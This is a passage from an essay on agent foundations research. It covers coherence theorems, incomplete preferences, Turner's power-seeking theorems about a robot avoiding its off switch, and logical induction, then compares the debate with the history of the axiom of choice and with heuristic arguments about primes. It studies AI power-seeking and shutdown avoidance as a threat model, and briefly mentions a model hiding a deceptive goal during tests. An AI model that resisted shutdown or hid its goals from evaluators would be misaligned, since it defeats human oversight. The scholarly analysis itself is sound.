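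Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays Thornley had criticised, was less willing to give up the original claim. He argued that if an agent's incomplete preferences don't rank two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete the money pump, and the agent won't object. Thornley answered that an agent following his rule would object. Yudkowsky then asked him for an example of something a powerful agent actually does that is incoherent but not dominated, and they did not agree on what would count.

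Another commenter noticed that Thornley's agent avoids dominated strategies without completeness only because it has foresight and follows a special rule. The commenter took this to show that avoiding such strategies doesn't happen automatically. Thornley agreed, and he thought that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can may well end up with something close to an expected-utility maximiser. He mainly denied that money pumps will probably lead a powerful agent that starts out with gaps in its preferences to fill them later. This disagreement is much narrower than the one over whether every capable agent must maximise expected utility.

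If agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid exploitation, an AI developer might want such gaps. Thornley has since proposed training agents to have no preference about how long they run before shutdown.

### Utility without goals

Shah had raised a more basic problem in 2018. For any agent, one can define a utility function over complete histories that gives one point whenever the agent does what it would in fact do in that situation, and none otherwise. The agent maximises this function, even if it is a robot whose motors twitch at random. So if we know only that an agent maximises *some* expected utility, we know almost nothing about whether it pursues goals in the way that worries people.

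He added that an argument for AI risk should work in a world without chance. In such a world, most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions are irrelevant. Their theorem then shows little more than that the agent's preferences are transitive, and no one would expect to derive a catastrophe from transitivity alone.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued against Shah that the arguments still support some pressure toward goal-directed behavior. One defender of the original reasoning also argued that training will remove any odd preference for running in circles, because developers grade AI systems on results and a system that does this will get poor grades. Another commenter called this argument valid but said that it adds a premise the theorem lacks. The theorem describes agents that already care about outcomes, so anyone applying it to AI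 must also argue that training produces such agents. Shah thinks there are plausible arguments that AI systems will be goal-directed, but he does not count the coherence theorems among them.

More recent work considers the question for language models. *Utility Engineering* (2025) defines coherent preferences as complete and transitive, and elicits and calculates utilities from language models. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the data that developers use to align models. People comparing two answers for this data generally have to pick one and cannot say that the answers are incomparable, so their preferences look complete in the data even if they are not.

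A model that picks each of two options half the time could be indifferent between them or could have a gap in its preferences. Thornley's test for telling these apart is to improve one option slightly and see whether the model starts to choose it reliably, as an indifferent model would. This experiment would be easy to run and would help show whether the theorem describes current systems, though later systems might differ.

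### Keeping options open

People worry about expected-utility maximisers largely because of what such systems might do to reach their goals. In 2008 Steve Omohundro suggested that AI systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to acquire power, an idea now called instrumental convergence. For example, a system that aims to make paperclips and one that aims to make people look happy can both do more if nobody switches them off.

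Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, and several colleagues proved a theorem that formalizes part of the idea that many different goals give an agent reason to seek power. His essay about the work, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, explains the theorem with small decision trees similar to this one. A robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a corridor that leads to Room 1 and Room 2. Wherever it ends up, it stays forever and keeps collecting that state's reward. The robot is patient enough that only the final state matters.

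Suppose the three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. There are six possibilities:

| Off | Room 1 | Room 2 | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Corridor |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Corridor |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Corridor |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Corridor |

The robot does best by staying on in four of the six cases, although it is never rewarded for staying on as such. The corridor leads to two final states and the off switch to one, so the best state is more often beyond the corridor. If the corridor led to 99 rooms and each final state were equally likely to be the best, only one reward function in a hundred would favour switching off.

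Turner measured an agent's power in a state by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of n rewards averages n/(n + 1). The robot can expect a reward of 1/2 if it switches itself off and 2/3 if it enters the corridor, so the corridor gives it more power.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021) contains the general theorems. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. Suppose the futures open to an agent after one action include a copy of those open after another, with the states relabeled. Then, under a technical condition on what other actions can reach, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards make the first action optimal as make the second. For very patient agents, comparing the final states can be enough,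 as in the robot's tree.

Proof also corrected the intuition that agents with most goals always seek power. Turner found an environment in which a skewed distribution of rewards makes a dead end the best destination about 91% of the time, even though the other path leaves the agent with more power. Researchers therefore have to check whether an environment meets the theorem's conditions. Critics thought readers would struggle to do this. One complained that readers needed about twenty definitions to understand what the theorems prove, and that informal summaries made the theorems sound more impressive than they were.

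### Why Turner changed his mind

The theorem concerns optimal policies, which training does not produce. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) acknowledged that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal for their reward.

They replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable if changing some setting, such as the goal, can redirect it from one outcome to many others. In the robot's tree, suppose that every setting that leads to Off has a matching one that leads to Room 1 and another that leads to Room 2. Most settings then lead into the corridor, even if the robot is a poor planner that picks the best of a few random plans. The weaker condition covers many more kinds of agent, but someone still has to show that training runs differ from one another in much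 the same way as these settings do.

On 16 May 2023 Turner added a note to the top of his essay about the original theorem, calling the essay "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that the theorem treats the reward function as the agent's goal and describes what an agent would do if it achieved that goal perfectly. Training uses reward to adjust a network, which may end up pursuing that reward, something that correlated with it in training, or nothing in particular. Turner has also written that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. He is less critical of the sequel, which he thinks might apply to realistic agents.

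Turner came to think the theorem was less relevant because his view of how training works had changed. Nobody had found a mistake in the proof. Others may disagree with him, but his judgment deserves weight because he had good reason to want the theorem to matter and had spent more time than almost anyone trying to show that it did.

### The argument since 2025

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts Turner's theorems but denies that they support fears of catastrophe. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To predict that AI systems will disempower humanity, he argues, one must show that they would want power enough to accept the harm to everyone else. An agent that is powerful in Turner's sense is only well placed to achieve its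 goals, which might be benign, such as saving the whales.

He also objects to predicting behaviour by counting states. Suppose the robot's designers replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states where the robot counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has eight states and there are still two rooms, each of the ten states is equally likely to be the best and eight of them are in Dreamland, so most reward functions send the robot there. If counting states is a good guide to behaviour, developers can make AI safe by adding states to Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, counting states was a bad way to predict whether it would avoid the off switch.

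This is a good objection to treating the count as a forecast. Defenders of the theorem could reply that people train AI systems to act in the outside world, so the systems' goals will distinguish many states there and very few in Dreamland. That may be true, but it is a claim about the goals that training produces, which the theorem does not establish.

Thorstad also objects that shuffling an agent's rewards does not show what that agent will do. A robot with rewards of 3 for Off, 2 for Room 1 and 1 for Room 2 switches itself off, whatever happens in the other rows of the table. The shuffled versions matter only if developers could easily have produced them by accident. Thorstad doubts that misalignment will be so severe. As part of his case, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and a refusal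 in a conversation is weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do working on its own.

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the original idea. He drops rewards and considers an agent that maximises the expected value of a randomly generated utility function over final outcomes. He then compares the sets of lotteries that different choices make available. If one choice offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to take it. If it extends the other's possibilities in every direction, the agent will take it with probability 1.

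To see why the stronger result holds, suppose the best plan available after the weaker choice gives three outcomes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. After the stronger choice, the agent can move at least a little probability from any outcome to any other. Unless it likes all three outcomes equally, it can do better by moving some from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Survival fits this pattern fairly well, since an agent that survives can usually do nothing and let happen whatever would have happened without it.

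Tarsney notes that his theorem does not apply to most real choices, because they open some possibilities and close others, so neither option gives more power in his sense. He expects it to be more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. He also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which he calls a substantive assumption, and he is sceptical of the usual argument for it, the one about sure losses. An expected-utility maximiser ranks its options in the same way whatever it has chosen before, whereas Thornley's agent remembers what it turned down. Using Tarsney's theorem to predict real AI systems therefore requires knowing whether those systems have gaps in their preferences.

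### A market in unproved theorems

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published *Logical Induction*, which contains probably the best-known theorem from MIRI's programme. The paper addresses logical uncertainty, the example Soares used in his exchange with Dewey. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs. But a sensible person without time to calculate a distant digit of π will put the chance that it is a 7 at about one in ten. Garrabrant and his colleagues wanted to explain what makes such an estimate reasonable.

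"Logical Induction" describes a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and its price is the reasoner's probability for that statement. Each day the market sets new prices, while a separate process proves more theorems. The traders are computer programs that decide what to buy and sell. A trader is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days. It exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. The reasoner satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

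Suppose traders can bet on each of a series of distant digits, using shares that pay $1 if the digit is a 7. The market always prices these shares at 30 cents. A simple program can sell one share for each digit, waiting for earlier bets to settle so that it never risks too much at once. If one digit in ten is a 7, the program takes in $300 on 1,000 sales, pays out about $100, and can repeat this forever. A market that meets the criterion must therefore move its prices towards 10 cents, unless some efficient program can find a better pattern in the digits.

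Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computer can meet the criterion. Their algorithm in effect combines all the efficient traders into one, then looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, however the statements turn out. They also showed that the criterion implies many properties that people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. The probabilities converge, and their limits obey the usual laws of probability. A reasoner that meets the criterion also comes to assign high probabilities to whole families of theorems well before anyone has proved each one, and its estimates of its own probabilities become accurate.

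The result gave anyone who doubted that an exact theory of such reasoning was possible good reason to reconsider, so it supports the truth claim for this part of agent foundations. It was less helpful on applicability, because the algorithm is far too slow to use and its guarantees concern the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes. An engineer cannot use the criterion to find out whether a particular network will make a bad mistake this year.

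The theorem did have some influence on funding. In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, far more than its $500,000 grant of the year before, and gave as one of its reasons a very positive review of the logical induction work by an outstanding machine-learning researcher. But the theorem was already available when Dewey published his assessment that year, and he still had doubts about applicability. A brilliant proof can reasonably persuade a funder that a group can solve hard problems and deserves more money without persuading anyone that the group has chosen the right problems.

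### Premises about mathematics and premises about machines

Thornley and Turner each drew attention to an assumption that others had treated as harmless. Thornley's was completeness, a mathematical condition, so he could remove it, exhibit an agent without it, and work out with Shah what remained of the argument. Turner had assumed that optimal behaviour for a reward function is a good model of what training produces. That is a claim about machines, and no further theorem about optimal policies could have shown whether it was true. Critics of logical induction doubted from the beginning that the theory would apply to real systems, and the proof did little to answer that doubt.

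In the 2025 discussion of Alex Altair's essay, his anonymous critic asked whether Altair had a complete answer to what coherence arguments prove about agents, and whether he thought he could answer it without new data. Thornley and Shah answered much of this question without data, using definitions and small examples. But nobody can work out from the axioms whether the networks that companies train have complete preferences, or whether they pursue the reward used to train them. Theorists who want their theorems to change research priorities will need someone to study those networks.

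## The axiom of choice and judging a principle by its results

Elliott Thornley could question completeness because it was an assumption that nobody had proved. Mathematicians also have to start from assumptions, which they call axioms. Since proofs begin from axioms, there may be no proof that can settle a dispute about one. In 1904 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the axiom of choice, which many of his colleagues rejected. Most mathematicians later accepted it, mainly because they needed it for other work.

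### One element from every set

According to the axiom of choice, for any collection of nonempty sets, there is a function that picks exactly one element from each set.

For a finite collection, mathematicians can prove this from the other axioms. They also don't need the axiom of choice for some infinite collections. For all pairs of different real numbers (the points on the number line), "pick the smaller number" works for every pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice* contrasts this with pairs of sets of real numbers, where there is no obvious way to choose. "Pick the set with the smaller least number" fails, for instance, because many sets of real numbers have no least number. The axiom guarantees that a choice function exists even for these pairs, but it doesn't provide a rule.

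People can often avoid the axiom if the candidates come in a numbered list, by taking the first one that qualifies. *A Gentle Introduction to the Axiom of Choice* (2025) gives an example from the study of sequences.

### Zermelo's proof

Zermelo wanted to prove a claim by Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, that every set has a well-ordering. A well-ordering is an order in which every non-empty part of the set has a first element. The usual order of the integers is not a well-ordering, because there is no smallest negative number. But the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on is one, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Math’s Final Axiom Proved So Controversial* points out. In 1883 Cantor called his claim a "law of thought". He needed it for his theory of infinite sizes, but he later came to think it required a proof. Nobody had found a well-ordering of the real numbers.

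Zermelo's proof took up three pages and went roughly like this:

1. Let M be any set. By the axiom of choice, there is a function γ that picks one element from every non-empty subset of M.
2. Put the element that γ picks from M first. Put the element that γ picks from the rest of M second, and so on. If M is {a, b, c}, and γ picks b from M and c from {a, c}, the order is b, c, a.
3. If M is infinite, there may always be elements left over, however long this goes on. So consider all the partial orderings built in this way, meaning well-ordered subsets of M in which each element is the one γ picks from everything that does not come before it.
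4. Any two of these partial orderings agree, because one is always the beginning of the other. They therefore fit together into a single ordering, L, of the same kind.
5. If L left out part of M, γ would pick an element from that part, and adding it to the end would give a longer ordering of the same kind. But L already includes all of them, so L must contain the whole of M.

The proof uses the axiom at step 1, and γ determines every later step. But nobody can say what γ is, so nobody can use the proof to write down a well-ordering of the real numbers.

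### The letters of 1905

Within a few years, mathematicians in at least six countries had published their views of Zermelo's proof. Martin-Löf (2006), in *100 years of Zermelo's axiom of choice*, notes that most of these views were critical. Four French mathematicians, René Baire, Émile Borel, Jacques Hadamard and Henri Lebesgue, discussed the proof in letters published in 1905.

Borel had objected to making uncountably many arbitrary choices, meaning more than anyone could number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Hadamard (1905) replied in his first letter in *Cinq lettres sur la théorie des ensembles* that Zermelo's choices did not depend on one another, so nobody had to make them in order and their number made no difference. He agreed that Zermelo had given no way to carry out the choices, but he thought that whether a function exists was a completely different question from whether anyone can describe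 it. He also pointed out that an important argument of Borel's about infinite series relied on the existence of correspondences Borel couldn't describe.

Baire was stricter than Borel. He complained that people talk about a "given" infinite set as if someone had handed them a bag of marbles. Even if he accepted that a set was given, he did not accept that all its subsets were given too, and he saw no meaning in choosing an element from each. Baire thought Zermelo had shown only that the idea led to no contradiction anyone could see.

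Lebesgue asked whether one can prove that a mathematical object exists without defining it. He thought mathematicians could build securely only if they answered no. He wrote that one can choose a single element by naming it, but choosing infinitely many requires a law, because nobody can name them one by one. Zermelo gave no such law. Lebesgue admitted that he had not always followed this standard. In his thesis he had proved that sets of a certain kind exist, though he doubted that anyone could ever name one.

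After reading Lebesgue's letter, Hadamard thought the question was completely clear. He answered yes, and the others answered no. He called these two conceptions of mathematics and said that nothing he had read gave him a reason to change his own, though he did not claim to impose it on anyone. But he did argue from history that Lebesgue's demand for a law was very similar to the old insistence, by opponents of Bernhard Riemann, that every function must have a formula. In his view, mathematics had made its most essential progress by accepting ideas that earlier mathematicians had excluded because nobody could describe them.

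None of the four had found a mistake in Zermelo's reasoning from step 1 onwards, and Lebesgue called it ingenious. Writing out more of the proof would not have helped, since they already agreed on which point was in dispute.

### Zermelo's defence

Zermelo answered his critics in 1908. He restated the axiom so that it no longer seems to involve choosing: if a set divides into separate non-empty parts, it has a subset that shares exactly one element with each part. He also published a new proof and listed the other assumptions it required. That list became the basis of modern set theory.

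The Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano had rejected the axiom because it did not follow from his own list of principles. Zermelo replied that Peano must have made that list by looking at how mathematicians reason and picking out principles that seemed evident and that mathematics needed. Zermelo argued that the same considerations supported the axiom of choice. *Believing the Axioms. I* (Maddy, 1988) separates Zermelo's defence into two arguments.

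One was that Cantor, Richard Dedekind and many others had relied on the axiom without stating it, which Zermelo thought only its self-evidence could explain. Maddy reports that the French critics Baire, Borel and Lebesgue had all used it unconsciously too, and Gregory Moore's history of the dispute, *Zermelo’s Axiom of Choice*, has a section called "Implicit Uses by Future Critics".

It is easy to use the axiom of choice without noticing. Suppose someone has infinitely many sets, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and can arrange the elements of each one in a numbered list. To list the elements of all the sets together, they write the lists one below another and read off the elements diagonally. But a set with more than one element can be listed in more than one way, so they have picked a list for each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for picking it.

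Zermelo also defended the axiom by its results. He presented seven theorems and problems that he thought mathematicians could not deal with without it, including the one about combining lists. His critics were free to identify which theorems needed the axiom and treat the rest as a separate subject, though he called that subject an artificially mutilated science. He insisted that "principles must be judged from the point of view of science", and not the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zermelo’s Axiomatization of Set Theory* compares his attitude to Euclid's treatment of parallel lines. Geometers cannot prove Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms, but they need it for familiar facts about triangles.

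The argument from use proves less than Zermelo wanted, because someone who finds they have relied on a principle can adopt only as much of it as they need. According to Maddy, the French school eventually did this, separating the versions of choice they found acceptable from those they didn't. They were also the first to state a weaker axiom, dependent choice, which permits an endless sequence of choices made one after another.

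### What proof could not settle

Kurt Gödel showed in the 1930s that the axiom of choice can't be disproved from the other standard axioms, provided those axioms are consistent. He described a restricted universe of sets, built in stages, in which every set is defined from earlier ones. The definitions can be arranged in an extremely long list, so one can always choose from a set by taking the element whose definition comes first. The axiom therefore holds in a universe where every set has the sort of definition Lebesgue had asked for.

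In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that the axiom of choice cannot be proved from the other axioms of set theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that those axioms allow a countably infinite collection of pairs of sets of real numbers to have no choice function. So there was a good reason nobody had found a general rule for choosing one set from each such pair.

The dates suggest that most mathematicians had made up their minds about the axiom before Cohen showed that logic could not decide it, although Quanta Magazine presents usefulness as the question that remained after his proof. Martin-Löf writes that the axiom was firmly established by the end of the 1930s because several branches of mathematics needed it. Bartel van der Waerden's textbook *Modern Algebra* shows how this happened. The 1930 edition used the axiom, and Dutch colleagues persuaded van der Waerden to leave it out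 of the 1937 edition. Other algebraists had not refuted Lebesgue, but they wanted the lost theorems back and protested so strongly that van der Waerden restored the axiom in 1950.

In an essay first published in 1947, on another of Cantor's problems, Gödel argued that an axiom could deserve acceptance for its consequences even if it did not seem evident. He compared such an axiom to a well-established theory in physics. He gave particular weight to consequences that could also be proved without the axiom, but only by much harder proofs. These are good evidence because someone who doubts the axiom can check them.

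But deciding which consequences count in an axiom's favour takes judgement. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom of choice to prove that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. Most mathematicians accepted this consequence. Many have been less willing to accept the axiom of constructibility, the claim that Gödel's restricted universe contains every set. As Maddy explains, its supporters call it simple and safe, and it answers many open questions. Its opponents think those answers are wrong. Gödel thought in 1938 that it completed set theory naturally, but by 1944 he had turned against it because he wanted axioms that allow as many sets as possible.

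### Mathematics without the axiom

Most mathematicians accepted the axiom of choice. Constructive mathematicians, who count something as existing only if they have a method for producing it, continued without Zermelo's version. Yet in 1967 one of them, Errett Bishop, wrote that choice functions do exist in constructive mathematics. If "every set in this collection has an element" means that we have a method for finding an element of each set, then that method is itself a way of choosing.

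Eight years later Radu Diaconescu showed that the axiom implies the law of excluded middle, the rule that every statement is either true or false. Constructive mathematicians do not accept this law. Martin-Löf explains how Bishop and Diaconescu could both be right. Bishop's method may give different answers for two descriptions of the same set, while the function in Zermelo's axiom must give the same answer for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a rule that counts the words in a description. The rule gives 3 for "rational featherless biped" and 2 for "human being", even if the two phrases describe the same creatures.

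Mathematicians never settled on a single answer to the question that divided Hadamard and Lebesgue. They worked out what follows from each answer, and those who disagreed could still check each other's proofs. Neither side had to win, because one mathematician's use of the axiom did not stop another from working without it.

### The record of basic theory

Supporters of agent foundations often appeal to results too, but to the results of other theories. Soares mentioned Turing, Shannon and Bayes in his reply to Dewey. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

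1. Alan Turing, Claude Shannon and Thomas Bayes gave exact accounts of things that people had understood only loosely: computation, information and learning from evidence.
2. Those accounts have repaid the effort many times over.
3. Agency is similar enough that it also has an exact and useful account.
4. People who look for that account now have a reasonable chance of finding it in time to use it.

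If all four are true, the work is worth doing. The first two are hard to dispute, but neither is about agency. The third combines the truth claim with the applicability claim, and the fourth is the tractability claim. The argument doesn't include the necessity claim, so someone could accept all of it and still think that other research should come first.

Alex Altair's anonymous critic attacked the third premise, arguing that computation may have been unusually easy to define well. Nobody has managed to do the same for some other ideas that seem to make sense, such as consciousness. Another commenter, Mateusz Bagiński, suggested that agents might belong with complex systems. Theorists can prove some neat things about these but have to learn much of the rest by observation and simulation.

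Turing may also be a less encouraging example than he seems. Altair wrote that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters doubted this. One remembered from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics set by David Hilbert, and Altair replied that he was not very confident of his own account. Hilbert had asked, in effect, for a mechanical method of deciding whether any given statement follows from given axioms. Turing needed an exact definition of a mechanical method to show that no such method existed. This gave him a definite question on which to test his definition, and agent foundations researchers would be in a stronger position if they had a similar one.

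The critic's complaint about a selection effect, that people forget the mathematics that came to nothing, bears on the fourth premise. Suppose a historian can name ten basic theories that transformed engineering. If people had seriously attempted twenty, the record would be superb. If they had attempted 2,000, only one in 200 would have succeeded. (These numbers are invented, because nobody seems to have counted the failures.)

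The commenter aysja accepted the selection effect but replied that most experiments are forgotten too. Aysja also argued that base rates leave out how much the successes are worth. Work such as Einstein's thought experiments, information theory and Turing machines accounts for a very large share of scientific progress. Even if only one attempt in 200 succeeds, a success worth 1,000 times the effort of an attempt gives an average return of five times the effort.

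This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the failure rate alone is a reason to give up on theory. The critic replied that scientists forget most experiments because observation has ruled something out, and that the theories on aysja's list lasted because people tested them. Theorists who cannot think of a relevant experiment may prove correct theorems for years without finding out that they chose the wrong subject.

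Aysja's point about value also helps less than it seems to in settling a priority dispute. Preventing an AI catastrophe would be worth an enormous amount, but experimenters are trying to prevent it too. If Asha's theory and Bruno's measurements could both avert it, the benefit is the same size for both, so the choice between them depends on how much each would improve the chances for the same money.

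### What would count as a result

Zermelo's seven examples helped the case for the axiom because many mathematicians already wanted those theorems. The people who used the axiom also judged it, so when algebraists told van der Waerden that they needed it, that nearly settled whether to accept it. In alignment, theorists would prove the theorems, engineers at AI companies would have to use them, and funders would pay for the work, so no single group could settle a question in this way.

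Logical induction is a real result by the theorists' standards, since it has many properties they had hoped for. In this respect it resembles replacement, another axiom of set theory. Maddy notes that the early arguments for replacement relied on its consequences within set theory, and that it had nothing like the wide applications of choice. Those arguments satisfied set theorists, but mathematicians in other fields had less reason to care about replacement until 1975, when Donald Martin used it to prove a result about fairly simple sets of real numbers.

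Gödel's preference for consequences that a doubter can check suggests a better test. Suppose Asha uses her theory of goals to predict which of two training methods will produce a model that accepts correction more readily. Bruno trains a model with each method and measures the results. He can see whether she was right without believing her theory. One correct prediction could be luck, but guessing would give eight correct answers out of eight only once in 256 attempts. If Bruno could have made the same predictions from his earlier measurements, her success would show that her theory is accurate but not that anyone needs it. Her correct predictions would be most persuasive where he had expected the opposite.

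The axiom of choice took more than thirty years to become part of ordinary mathematics. If a theory of agents took as long, counting from MIRI's 2014 agenda, engineers would accept it in the late 2040s, well after the leaders of AI companies expect AI to be doing all AI research. But agent foundations researchers do not need everyone's agreement before then. A few results that engineers want and cannot get more easily in another way would be enough to change some people's priorities. Zermelo had his seven examples within four years, but agent foundations researchers still have no such list after more than a decade.

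Alignment researchers also can't always leave a question open as mathematicians did. Asha and Bruno can continue their research if they both have funding. But a company about to release a powerful system has to decide whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. If Asha thinks the decision requires a theory of goals and Bruno thinks his measurements are enough, the company can't act on both opinions.

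### Do the critics rely on agent theory?

Asha could also try Zermelo's argument from use. Experimenters who see little value in agent foundations still talk about what a model is trying to do, whether it is pursuing a goal and whether it is deceiving someone. Even Altair's critic relied on the idea of an agent when asking how far AI systems behave like one.

But using a word is different from using an axiom. A proof that depends on the axiom of choice fails without it. Doctors talk about health, but their treatments would still work if philosophers showed that health has no exact definition. Asha would need to find a conclusion of Bruno's that fails without a theory of agency.

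Some of his conclusions would still hold. To report that a model gave false answers to 5% of his questions, he needs only the correct answers and a way of counting. But if he reports that further training removed the model's goal of deceiving people, rather than teaching it to hide that goal during tests, he is relying on a distinction between having a goal and showing it. If he can't say what would make that distinction true of a network, Asha has found a gap in his argument.

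Bruno could fill the gap as the French mathematicians did, by adopting no more than he needs. He might define a goal, for this kind of model only, as an internal feature that predictably changes the model's choices when he alters it. Asha would have shown that his work needs some concept of a goal, but to show that it needs hers, she would have to find a case where his definition gives the wrong answer and hers gives the right one.

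## Heuristic arguments

Mathematicians adopted the axiom of choice without a proof. They also hold firm opinions about statements that somebody may still prove or refute, and they need these opinions to decide what to work on. Franklin (2020), in *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice*, gives the example of a supervisor choosing a problem for a doctoral student. The student must have a good chance of solving at least part of the problem in three years, and most unsolved problems are too hard for that. The supervisor has to judge whether a problem is tractable without a proof that it is.

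Some of these opinions are tacit intuitions, and others rest on heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument gives good reason to expect a mathematical fact without proving it, and further information can overturn the argument. Other people can check and correct its steps.

### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many of them, but it is fairly easy to estimate how many lie below one million.

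According to the prime number theorem, about one in every ln n numbers near n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million, ln n is 13.8, so about 7% of numbers are prime. In the 1930s the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér proposed treating the primes as a random set that includes each n independently with probability 1/ln n. In this model, n and n + 2 are both prime with probability about 1/(ln n)². Adding up these probabilities for every n below one million gives about 6,250 pairs.

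*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses twin primes as its first example, following the mathematician Terence Tao. The chance that n and n + 2 are both prime is estimated by multiplying the probabilities that each is prime. This step relies on the presumption of independence, which treats quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think they are related.

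In this case there is an obvious reason. If n is odd then so is n + 2, which doubles its chance of being prime. The British mathematicians G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood worked out the effect of every possible divisor in the 1920s:

- Two unrelated numbers are both odd with probability 1/4, but n and n + 2 are both odd with probability 1/2. The estimate should therefore double.
- Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. But n and n + 2 both avoid it only if n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, which has probability 1/3. This multiplies the estimate by (1/3) ÷ (4/9) = 3/4.
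- For any odd prime p, the same reasoning multiplies the estimate by (1 − 2/p) ÷ (1 − 1/p)², which is very close to 1 when p is large.

| Divisors taken into account | Total correction | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6,250 |
| 2 | 2 | 12,500 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 9,370 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 1.41 | 8,780 |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 1.37 | 8,540 |
| All primes | 1.32 | 8,250 |

The true count is 8,169. The first estimate was almost a quarter too low, and the fully corrected one is about 1% too high.

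Hardy and Littlewood derived the figure of 1.32 from divisibility alone, without fitting it to the data, and the same reasoning gives corrections for other gaps between primes. For primes that differ by 4, the correction is again 1.32. For primes that differ by 6, it is twice as large, because n and n + 6 are either both multiples of 3 or both not. This predicts about 8,250 pairs below one million that differ by 4 and 16,500 that differ by 6. The true counts are just over 8,100 and about 16,400.

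The method can also go completely wrong. Christiano and his colleagues point out that the uncorrected model predicts, with probability 1, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. A probability calculated this way accounts for chance within the model, but not for unnoticed reasons the model might be wrong.

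### Why a precise prediction counts for more

Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that every even number above 4 is the sum of two odd primes. Computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but Gowers (2023) argues in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* that mathematicians have a much better reason to believe it. A random model of the primes, adjusted for small divisors, also predicts how many ways each even number can be written as such a sum, and for large numbers the predictions match the actual counts very closely. For example, the model predicts that even multiples of 3 have on average about twice as many ways as other even numbers, and 96 can be written in seven ways but 98 in only three.

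The mathematician George Pólya observed in 1954 that a conjecture gains much more credibility from a consequence that would otherwise be improbable than from one that was likely anyway. Gowers explains why with Bayes's formula, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let A be the claim that the primes behave as the model says, and let B be something that follows from A. After finding that B is true, the probability of A should be

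P(A) ÷ [P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A)].

Suppose A implies B, and somebody gives A a probability of 50%. If B had a 90% chance of being true even if A were false, learning that B is true raises the probability of A only to 53%. If B had a 5% chance, it raises the probability of A to 95%. Learning that some large even number is a sum of two primes is weak evidence, because primes are common enough for this to happen anyway. An accurate prediction of the number of ways to write it as such a sum is stronger evidence, because it would be very unlikely if the model were badly wrong.

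### Where the random model fails

In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that Cramér's model is wrong about some short stretches of numbers, such as those that begin at x and have length (ln x)³. If x is 10¹⁰⁰, the stretch covers about 12 million numbers, and the model predicts about 53,000 primes, with typical random variation of roughly 230. This variation becomes a smaller fraction of the total as x grows, so in the model errors of 1%, or any other fixed percentage, eventually stop happening. Maier proved that for the real primes, errors of at least some fixed percentage keep recurring forever, both above and below the prediction. The same is true if the exponent 3 is replaced by any other number greater than 2.

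Divisibility is again the cause. Let Q be the product of all the primes up to some limit. For any whole number j, kQ + j is a multiple of one of those primes exactly when j is. The pattern of small divisors just after zero therefore repeats after every multiple of Q. Maier used the fact that such a stretch can contain noticeably more or fewer numbers without small divisors than independence would suggest. Only those numbers can be prime, so the stretch can have too many or too few primes.

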